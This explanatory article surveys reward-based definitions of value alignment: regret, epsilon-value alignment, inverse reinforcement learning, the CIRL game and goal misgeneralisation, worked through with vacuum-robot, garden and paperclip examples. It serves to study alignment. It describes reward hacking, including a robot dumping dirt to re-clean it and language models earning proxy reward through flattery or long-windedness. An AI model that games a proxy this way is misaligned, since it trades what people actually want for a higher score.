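# Reward-Based Definitions of Value Alignment

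## Why define alignment in terms of reward?

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial agent act as people want. Some machine learning theorists define alignment precisely by assuming that a person's wishes can be expressed as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every situation the agent might bring about, with higher numbers for situations the person prefers. An agent is then value aligned if its way of choosing actions earns the most reward possible, or close to it.

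The concern behind the definition predates it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in once it has started, whoever uses it needs to know that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one "we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could be bankrupted by a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

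*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with Wiener's warning and pairs it with an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt. The rule seems reasonable, but the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

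The robot in this story behaves optimally for the function its designer wrote down, but the designer wrote down the wrong one. Theorists therefore distinguish two functions. The *true reward* expresses what the human wants and is the standard for judging the agent. The *proxy reward* is the learned or hand-written function that the agent optimises instead. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), human preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so in practice agents work from proxies. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, the proxy might be the number of unit tests the code passes, or a model fitted to human judgements of its work. Language models have the same problem as the vacuum robot. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists long-windedness and flattery among the ways a model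 can score well on a proxy while doing worse on the true objective.

### States, policies and regret

The mathematics rests on the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The world then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$.

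*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses *environment* to mean everything in the MDP except the reward function. This split is useful because it separates how the world works from what somebody wants from it. Two people who share a house share an environment but may have different reward functions.

A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* from a state $s$ is the sum of discounted rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

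$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats, and $V^{\star}(s)$ is the value it earns from $s$. *Regret*, $V^{\star}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much the human loses because the agent follows $\pi$ instead of an optimal policy. Both values use the true reward.

A simplified version of the vacuum robot shows how these quantities behave. The floor is either clean or dirty. The robot can clean or wait when the floor is dirty, and it can wait or dump its dirt when the floor is clean. Every action succeeds, and waiting leaves the floor unchanged. The true reward is 1 for each time step that begins with a clean floor and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward is 1 for each act of cleaning and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

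The first example is a robot that cleans a dirty floor and then waits. Starting from a clean floor, it earns a true reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of this state is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Starting from a dirty floor, the robot earns nothing at the first step and then continues from a clean floor, so the value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. No policy does better from either state, so these values are optimal.

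The robot that alternates between dumping and cleaning earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on from a clean floor, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.26$. From a dirty floor, the same sequence starts one step later and is worth $0.9 \times 5.26 \approx 4.74$. The proxy values are calculated in the same way, and the table also includes a robot that never does anything.

| Policy | True value from clean / dirty | Regret from clean / dirty | Proxy value from clean / dirty |
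|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then wait | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Clean and dump in turn | 5.26 / 4.74 | 4.74 / 4.26 | 4.74 / 5.26 |
| Always wait | 10 / 0 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 0 |

From a dirty floor, dumping earns more than five times as much proxy reward as the sensible policy, but the human loses about 47 per cent of the available value. The two functions rank the first two policies in opposite orders, which is the usual test of a bad proxy. In the survey of reward hacking, a proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's preference order.

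Regret also depends on where the agent starts. The idle robot looks faultless when the floor is clean, so Brown and colleagues define ε-value alignment as requiring low regret from every state.

Regret above zero, however, does not show whether an agent helps or does harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that most notions of regret measure the distance from the best case, and that an agent can fall short of the best case and still do good. The paper proposes comparing performance with a *baseline value*, the value the human gets if nobody deploys the agent. In the table, this is the value of the robot that always waits, since it leaves the floor as it would be with no robot in the house. Compared with this baseline, the dumping robot raises the value from 0 to 4.74 when the floor starts dirty, but lowers it from 10 to 5.26 when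 the floor starts clean. Its regret is nearly the same in both cases. Zero regret is still a strong guarantee, because an optimal policy is never worse than doing nothing where doing nothing is an option.

### Inferring the reward, and the coffee problem

If designers cannot write down the true reward, a machine may be able to infer it by watching people. Stuart Russell posed this problem, now known as *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. IRL instead starts with observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward function under which that assumption holds.

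Suppose a machine tries to infer a person's reward by watching them sweep the floor whenever it is dirty and leave it alone when it is clean. A reward of 1 for each act of sweeping doesn't fit this behaviour, because the person would then tip the dirt out again to sweep more. A reward of 1 for a clean floor does fit, but so does a reward of 2 for a clean floor, and so does a reward of 0 for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell considered it a key issue that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and chose among them with a heuristic that favours rewards that most clearly separate the observed policy from worse ones.

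Defining alignment in terms of reward has two advantages over having the machine copy what a person does. The first is that a reward function carries over to new circumstances, which a record of movements often does not. If a robot has memorised somebody's path round the room with a broom, that path is of little use once the furniture moves, whereas a robot with the reward function can compute a new policy for the new layout. The second is that a reward function can cover tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a designer who rewards an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They also see a danger here, because the space of possible strategies is vast and a capable agent may find extreme ones. An agent that only imitates people runs less of that risk but gives up most of the benefit.

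Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the idea that IRL solves the alignment problem by itself, with a robot inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour and acting on it. One is that the robot would adopt the reward function as its own. For example, people's behaviour often shows that they want coffee, especially in the morning. A robot that adopted this reward function would try to get coffee for itself, when the person wants it to fetch coffee for them.

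The problem is that "one point when I have coffee" refers to different states depending on whether the human or the robot applies it. If the function is instead "one point when this person has coffee", it refers to the same states for both, and the robot's best policy is to go to the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this flaw as easy to fix. The robot should have a single, fixed objective, which is to maximise reward *for the human* rather than to copy the human's desires, and it should get better at this as it learns what the human's reward is.

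They consider the other flaw harder to fix. IRL assumes that the machine watches a person do the task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, but standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this.

### What a formal definition is for

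Brown and colleagues quote one of the Asilomar AI Principles, a published set of guidelines for the field, which asks that highly autonomous systems be designed so that their goals and behaviours will align with human values for as long as they operate. Few people would object to this principle, but nobody could use it to determine whether a particular robot complies. Regret, by contrast, is a number, so theorists can prove results about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for instance, proved that demonstrating a task exactly as an expert would do it alone is not always the most useful way to teach a robot. They could then test this result experimentally by comparing the regret of the robot's policy under two ways of teaching.

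A learning algorithm can be designed to reduce regret, and a test can use regret to set a pass mark. Brown and colleagues want a "driver's test" for machines, a short list of questions that a human could put to any agent to check whether it is aligned. The pass mark would be the largest regret the human will tolerate, like the number of mistakes allowed in a driving test.

Other work uses "value alignment" much more loosely. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on the subject from a search that ran to November 2023, and analysed 85 of them in full. They found that definitions were "diverse and often shallow", where papers gave one at all, and that some researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what should be aligned with. Some of the work treats alignment as coordinating objective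 functions, a view they think probably descends from the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They themselves define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, with no mention of a reward function.

### A property of a policy, or the solution of a game

Researchers who define alignment by reward do so in two ways. For Brown and colleagues, alignment is a property of one agent's policy. Given the human's reward function and an environment, the policy is aligned if its regret is low enough, regardless of how the agent acquired it. A robot whose programmer guessed the right reward function by luck is as well aligned as one that spent a year learning it.

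Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the alignment problem as a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the most reward on average over the reward functions the human might have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from what the machine has not been told, because designers who could state the correct reward function could program it in. Employees, by contrast, have desires of their own, which is why economists worry about incentives. The argument about AI assumes that the machine optimises whatever function its designers give it. Anyone who doubts this of a particular system has reason to doubt that the game describes it.

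The two definitions can give different results for the same robot. The vacuum robot might find a pile of sawdust that could be rubbish or something its owner is saving for a job. A robot that plays the game well may wait to see what the owner does. If the pile turns out to be rubbish, the delay has reduced the reward, and the robot has positive regret compared with one that knew all along. Under the first definition it was not exactly aligned while it waited, but under the second it did nothing wrong, since no robot with the same information could have expected to do better.

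Brown and colleagues write that CIRL and related work try to make a learning agent converge on the human's values, but provide no way to check whether it has done so. Their own test is for an agent that has already finished learning, and it requires only that the human provide a standard to test against. The CIRL game requires more of the human, whose policy is half of the solution. If an owner gives misleading signals about the sawdust, a robot can play its own part perfectly and still be wrong about what to do.

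## When does a policy count as aligned with a human's reward function?

If alignment is a property of a policy, a definition needs a limit on regret and a rule for where the limit applies. Brown and colleagues write the limit as ε, the Greek letter epsilon, and apply it everywhere. For a human with reward function $R$, a policy $\pi$ is *ε-value aligned* in an environment if

$$V_R^{\star}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

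The subscript $R$ means that the human's reward measures both values. When ε is 0, the policy has *exact value alignment*, meaning it loses no value from any state. The vacuum robot that alternates between dumping and cleaning had regrets of 4.74 and 4.26, so it is ε-value aligned for any ε of 4.74 or more. The idle robot is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 9.

A policy is exactly aligned if and only if, in every state, each action it takes with positive probability is optimal under the human's reward function. A robot that takes a suboptimal action in one state, one time in a million, is not exactly aligned.

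### A delivery robot and a flower bed

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a garden gate to a front door. It can cut through a flower bed, which takes one step on the path and one on the flowers, or go around it, which takes three steps on the path. It chooses once, at the gate, and cannot turn back. Every episode ends at the door, so the example doesn't need discounting.

The human's reward depends on two features, path steps (weight −1) and flower cells (weight −5). Cutting through gives the human a reward of −1 − 5 = −6, and going round gives −3, so a robot that cuts through has a regret of 3.

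Suppose the robot now has its own reward function, with weights of −1 and −3, which puts less weight on the flowers than the human's does. Under the robot's function, cutting through is worth −4 and going round is worth −3, so it goes round. Its regret is zero, so it is exactly aligned with the human even though their reward functions differ.

Brown and colleagues have a general result that covers this case. A *rational agent*, in their sense, is one whose every action is optimal under some reward function $R'$ of its own. Let $\mathrm{OPT}(R)$ stand for the set of all policies that are optimal under $R$. A rational robot is then exactly aligned with the human if

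$$\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)$$

Every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward must also be optimal for the human's. The robot follows some policy in $\mathrm{OPT}(R')$. By the inclusion, that policy is also in $\mathrm{OPT}(R)$, so it has zero regret. In the garden, both sets contain only the policy of going round.

The rewards don't have to be equal because a rational agent's behaviour depends on which policies are optimal, and many reward functions have the same optimal policies. A robot with weights of −10 and −50 makes the human's choice in every garden, although its weights are much further from the human's than −1 and −3 are. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, a paper on measuring the difference between reward functions, that two reward functions can be numerically far apart and rank all policies identically, or be very close and rank them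 in opposite orders.

They also list every change to a reward function that preserves the whole ranking of policies. The first is multiplying it by a positive number. The second is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the garden, where $\gamma$ is in effect 1, this might add reward for each step closer to the door and subtract the same amount for each step away. The added rewards along any route sum to the door's number minus the gate's, so both routes gain equally. The third moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Exact alignment requires less than an identical ranking, because a robot that never picks a bad policy can rank the bad ones in any order.

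A reward of zero for everything fails the condition because it makes every policy optimal, including the one that goes through the flowers. A robot with this reward might go round them by chance, but the reward doesn't favour that route. For the same reason, assuming that the robot is rational doesn't by itself rule out any policy. Brown and colleagues assume rationality because it ties behaviour to a reward function, so someone who knows the robot's reward can predict what it will do in states where nobody has watched it. Their test for alignment relies on this, since it checks the robot's reward weights against a set of inequalities.

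### One environment at a time

The robot that undervalues flowers takes the right route when the detour is three steps long. In the next table, the length of the detour varies, but both reward functions stay the same.

| Steps to go round | Human's value, round / through | Robot's value, round / through | Robot's route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 / −6 | −3 / −4 | Round | 0 |
| 4 | −4 / −6 | −4 / −4 | Either | 0 or 2 |
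| 5 | −5 / −6 | −5 / −4 | Through | 1 |
| 6 | −6 / −6 | −6 / −4 | Through | 0 |
| 7 | −7 / −6 | −7 / −4 | Through | 0 |

With a detour of five steps, the human still prefers to go round, which scores −5, rather than cut through the flowers, which scores −6. The robot cuts through, so its regret is 1. It is therefore misaligned in this garden, even though the same robot is exactly aligned in another. With a detour of seven steps it is aligned again, because the human would also cut through.

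The two ties show why the direction of the inclusion matters. At four steps, the robot is indifferent but the human is not. The inclusion fails because one of the robot's optimal policies is bad for the human. Inclusion is sufficient for alignment, but it isn't necessary, because the robot may still happen to choose well. At six steps, the human is indifferent, and the inclusion holds because the robot's only optimal policy is one of the human's two.

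*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inclusion to classify environments. The agents in the paper train on many *levels*, which are variants of one task, such as mazes with different layouts. In the main example, a mouse should find a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal. A level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and so is the garden with the three-step detour.

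Training on levels like these cannot correct a wrong goal, since pursuing it there loses no reward. The error appears later, when the cheese is somewhere else and the mouse runs skilfully to an empty corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. A finding of exact alignment must therefore name the environment. Some differences between reward functions are harmless in every environment. For example, a robot whose weights are a positive multiple of the human's is exactly aligned in any garden, but this is not guaranteed for a robot with weights of −1 and −3.

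### The worst state or the average

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximize average value over the states where an agent might start. The definition of ε-value alignment is stricter, because average regret can be low even when regret in a rare state is large. Suppose the robot works in a hundred gardens, and only one has the five-step detour while the rest have three steps. If the robot starts equally often at each gate, its average regret is 0.01. But if the hundred gardens are treated as one large environment, the robot is not ε-value aligned for any ε below 1.

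Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that a policy passes training if its average shortfall is at most ε. If at most a fraction ε of the training levels are distinguishing, then some policy passes yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training. Such a policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most ε. The share of distinguishing levels may be different after training. If 90 per cent of the new levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than 0.5 on each, the average loss can exceed 0.45.

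Their second theorem concerns training that minimises the *largest* regret on any mixture of levels. A policy within ε of the best possible result by this measure has an average regret of at most ε, whatever levels it meets later. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle have zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of the best result has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on average. Brown and colleagues use the same logic but require the guarantee for every state rather than every level.

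Experiments in three maze games partly support the theory. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a fixed mixture of levels, the agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third game, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The researchers then had an adversary search for training levels where the agent's regret was high. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

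That version could calculate the best possible return on each level exactly, which is rarely possible in practice. Another version edited levels in the same way but estimated the best return from what agents had achieved so far, and it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Agents in that game seldom earned a high return on the rare levels by chance, so the adversary's estimates of regret were misleading. The method also needs a correct reward signal on the rare levels, where a designer is most likely to have got the reward wrong.

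Requiring low regret from every state also has a drawback. A delivery robot might always go round the flower bed but drive in circles if somebody put it down in the middle. Its regret from the gate is zero, but it fails the definition because of a state it would never enter by itself. Whether this is too strict depends on how likely people are to move the robot. The requirement is also hard to check. In a pilot study with a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues labelled a reward function as aligned if the driving it produced looked reasonable to them. They acknowledged that this ignores states that a sensible driver would hardly ever reach, so a reward function they labelled as aligned might not be aligned everywhere.

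### What the size of ε means

A limit on regret has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. Multiplying the human's weights by ten, from −1 and −5 to −10 and −50, leaves the human's preferences unchanged but raises the regret of cutting through the flowers in the first garden from 3 to 30. With ε set at 5, a robot that cuts through counts as aligned on the original scale but not on the new one. Exact alignment avoids this problem because it requires a regret of zero, which rescaling doesn't change.

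In their simulated driving experiments, Brown and colleagues scale the true weights to unit length before trying values of ε from 0 to 5. This fixes the size of the weights, but how strict a given ε is also depends on the length of the task. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the most an agent can lose is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when the discount factor is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. An ε of 5 therefore allows half of the largest possible loss at a discount factor of 0.9 and a twentieth at 0.99.

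A different remedy is to measure regret as a fraction of something. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots to judge for themselves when a person had shown them enough examples of a task. Their weights already had unit length, but they still considered a threshold in raw reward units "uninterpretable". They divide regret by the regret of a policy that picks every action at random:

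$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{V^{\star} - V^{\pi}}{V^{\star} - V^{\text{random}}}$$

The values here are averages over starting states. An optimal policy has a regret of 0 per cent, a random policy has 100 per cent, and a policy worse than random has more than 100 per cent. A person can therefore ask for a regret of at most 5 per cent without knowing the units of reward. Skalse and colleagues instead divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies, so the worst policy has a regret of 100 per cent.

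Both measures remove the effect of multiplying the weights by ten, but they also remove differences in the size of the loss, which the human may care about. In the garden with the three-step detour, a robot that chooses at random is worth −4.5 on average, so its regret is 1.5, and the robot that cuts through scores 3/1.5, or 200 per cent. With the five-step detour, the random robot's regret is 0.5 and the score is 1/0.5, again 200 per cent. By the measure of Skalse and colleagues, both errors score 100 per cent, although the human loses three times as much in the first garden as in the second. Any wrong choice between two routes gets these same scores, however little the human minds. Normalised regret works well for comparing policies within one environment, but raw regret on a fixed scale is more informative for deciding which of several environments has the most serious problem.

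### Behaviour and motive

The definition judges a policy by the rewards it earns for the human, regardless of the agent's reasons. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the alignment problem as ensuring that an AI system "is trying to do what a human wants it to do", which some researchers call *intent alignment*. An agent can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. A robot that means to spare the flowers but has a faulty map is trying to do what the human wants, but it has positive regret. The robot with weights of −1 and −3 has zero regret in the first garden, although it undervalues the flowers.

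Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a practical reason to look inside a system. Two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in quite different ways, and the difference may affect their behaviour only in new conditions. They conclude that testing behaviour is not enough to assure the safety of widely used general systems.

A defender of the behavioural definition could answer that this objection applies only when the chosen environment is too small. If the environment includes every garden where the robot will ever work, its undervaluing of flowers produces regret in some of them, and the robot counts as misaligned. This answer seems right about the definition, but it doesn't help anyone who has to apply it, because nobody can watch the robot in every garden. The robot's internal workings are therefore evidence about how it will behave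 in the gardens nobody has checked, even though they aren't part of the definition.

### Why learning might favour a simpler policy with more regret

Whether a policy is aligned also does not depend on how it was learned, though the learning process may affect how likely an aligned policy is to arise. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) call a policy "misaligned" if the gap in regret between it and a safe optimal policy exceeds a certain threshold. They argue that learning can favour a misaligned policy because it is simpler, even when the agent trains on the true reward.

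Their theory describes an idealised learner that holds a probability distribution over all possible settings of a neural network's parameters. After $n$ trajectories, or complete runs through the task, the probability of a setting is proportional to its initial probability times $e^{-nG_n}$, where $G_n$ is the estimated regret of the policy the setting produces. Settings with low regret therefore gain probability as data comes in. A group of neighbouring settings can also have a high total probability because the group is large. In this theory, a policy is simple, with a lower complexity $\lambda$, if many small changes to the parameters barely change its regret.

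Elliott and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, the learner's preference among such groups depends mainly on the quantity

$$F_n \approx nG_n + \lambda \log n$$

where lower is better and the logarithm is natural. Suppose one policy has more regret than another by $\delta G$ but is simpler by $\delta\lambda$. The learner prefers the simpler policy as long as

$$\delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G$$

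The right-hand side grows with $n$, so the learner eventually prefers the policy with less regret, but the switch takes longer when failures are rarer. Suppose that a policy that goes round in the gardens with a five-step detour is more complex by 200 than one that ignores the difference. If one garden in ten has the longer detour, ignoring it gives an average regret of 0.1, and the learner switches to the better policy after about 20,000 trajectories. If one garden in a hundred has it, the average regret is 0.01 and the learner switches after about 250,000.

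Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had made the same argument for networks that learn from fixed data. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that gets most cases right may need fewer effective parameters than the full set of rules. When data is limited, training can produce the shortcut even if the intended behaviour is the single best fit to the data. If so, writing down the correct reward function is not enough to produce an aligned agent.

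To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained agents on a simplified version of the cheese game, an open 11 by 11 grid small enough for them to calculate regret exactly. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. In the second stage it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way, and in the third it took a shortest path to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply at each change while estimated complexity rose, averaging 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages over 25 training runs. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have kept heading for the corner, which is misaligned if the designer wanted it to find the cheese.

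The experiment supports the prediction that simple policies with high regret come first. It is weaker evidence that learning would settle on one, since these agents went on to find the optimal policy. The theory also has gaps. The proof requires that no lucky run can beat the optimal expected return, which holds when actions have deterministic outcomes. For a policy that is only locally optimal, as a misaligned policy would be, the proof needs a further condition that must be checked case by case. The theory describes updating a distribution over all parameter settings, whereas neural networks learn by adjusting one setting in small steps. Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two processes open.

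They also average regret over starting states, which makes their standard more lenient than that of Brown and colleagues. A policy whose average regret exceeds ε must have regret above ε from at least one state, so it fails both standards. But a policy that does badly only in rare states may pass the average standard and fail the stricter one.

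## What does alignment mean when the machine does not know the reward?

Regret compares a policy with the best one for the human's true reward. A robot that is still learning what the human wants can't make this comparison. It can only do what seems best on the evidence it has, and much of that evidence is what the human chooses to show it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore define the alignment problem for the human and the robot together, as a CIRL game.

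### The parts of the game

A CIRL game is an MDP with two players and a reward that only one of them knows. Formally, it is a tuple, or ordered list of parts:

$$\langle S,\ \{A_{\text{human}}, A_{\text{robot}}\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of world states. In a workshop, a state might record where the robot and its owner are and whether a pile of sawdust is still on the floor.
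- $A_{\text{human}}$ and $A_{\text{robot}}$ are the actions open to each player.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, represents what this particular human wants, such as whether the sawdust is rubbish or something to keep.
- $R$ is the reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and $\theta$. The robot knows this formula but not the value of $\theta$ to put into it.
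- $P_0$ is a probability distribution over starting states and values of $\theta$. Both players know it, and it supplies the robot's initial belief.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The game begins with a state and a value of $\theta$ drawn from $P_0$. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. $\theta$ stays fixed throughout the game, so the model leaves out people who change their minds. At each time step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees what the other did, the same reward counts towards both players' scores, and the world moves to its next state. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions so far but not on past rewards, which could reveal $\theta$.

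The best pair of policies is the one that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{human}},\,\pi_{\text{robot}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s_0,\theta)\sim P_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t, a^{\text{human}}_t, a^{\text{robot}}_t;\theta)\right]$$

An owner who takes a moment to show the robot which piles to leave alone will have a more useful robot afterwards. The robot gains by paying attention because its score is the owner's reward, although neither player is rewarded directly for teaching or learning. An earlier model of assistance treated the human as part of the environment, which left out any incentive to teach.

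*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles from Russell that underlie games of this kind. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In CIRL, these principles correspond to the shared reward, the hidden $\theta$ and the human actions that the robot observes.

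### Why the belief is all the robot needs to remember

Cooperative games are very hard to solve in general when the players have different private information. Each player may have to keep track of everything it has seen and everything the other might have seen, and the running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. CIRL games are easier because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a single-agent problem.

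The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees what the robot sees and so doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible $\theta$. In the workshop, the coordinator might tell the robot to wait and tell the owner to sweep up the pile if it is rubbish and walk round it if it is worth keeping. The owner then takes the action that fits the true case.

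*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this change loses nothing. For any pair of policies, the coordinator can issue the actions and rules that the pair would have followed. Conversely, both players see everything the coordinator sees, so each can work out the coordinator's instructions and follow them without a coordinator.

The result is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which an agent acts without seeing the whole state. Here the state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. A workshop with 1,000 world states and 5 possible reward parameters has 5,000 hidden states. In the general two-player problem, the hidden state would also include each player's history of observations, which grows at every step.

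The robot therefore needs to remember only its belief about $\theta$. Rewards and state changes depend on the past only through the current state and $\theta$. The robot can see the current state, so the past is useful to it only as evidence about $\theta$, and its belief already includes that evidence. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts on the current state and its belief, and the human acts on the current state, the robot's belief, and $\theta$.

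When the human takes action $a$, the robot updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s, b;\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s, b;\theta')}$$

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that its owner wants to keep the sawdust. An owner who wants to keep it walks round the pile with probability 0.8, and an owner who doesn't walks round it with probability 0.2. If the robot sees the owner walk round the pile, its probability that the owner wants to keep the sawdust rises to 0.8. If owners of both kinds always walked round piles, that probability would stay at 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) points out that the change in belief depends on the human's entire policy, not only on the action the robot sees.

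The single-agent problem can still be large. The coordinator has to choose a rule that assigns a human action to each $\theta$, and there are $|A_{\text{human}}|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules. With four human actions and five possible values of $\theta$, there are 1,024 rules to consider for each robot action.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot. In the game, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start. The total value of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is therefore $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$.

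The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The game ends there, with no discounting.

The robot's turn is easier to analyse. It will get no more evidence, so it should choose the action with the highest expected reward under its belief. The reward is linear in $\theta$, so the robot can act as if $\theta$ equalled its mean $m$. Making 50 of each gives a reward of 50 whatever $\theta$ is, and making 90 staples gives an expected reward of $90(1-m)$. The robot should therefore make staples if $m$ is below 4/9, paperclips if $m$ is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

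Now suppose the human acts like an expert working alone and makes whatever is worth most on that turn. Two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$, two paperclips are worth $2\theta$, and one of each is worth 1. The expert makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

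A human who knows how the robot will respond is really choosing among three totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total | Worth to the human | Worth at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

The human is indifferent between staples and one of each when $51 = 92(1-\theta)$, which gives $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By the same reasoning, the human should switch to paperclips at $\theta = 51/92$, or about 0.554. Between these two values, the human should make one of each.

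At $\theta = 0.49$, an expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. Making one of each gives up 0.02 on that turn, but the robot then makes supplies worth 50 instead of 45.9. The total is 51 rather than 46.92.

The robot has no reason to respond differently once the human does this. If the human makes two staples, the robot can now infer that $\theta$ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still best. If the human makes one of each, the robot can infer that $\theta$ lies in the middle range, with a mean of 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best.

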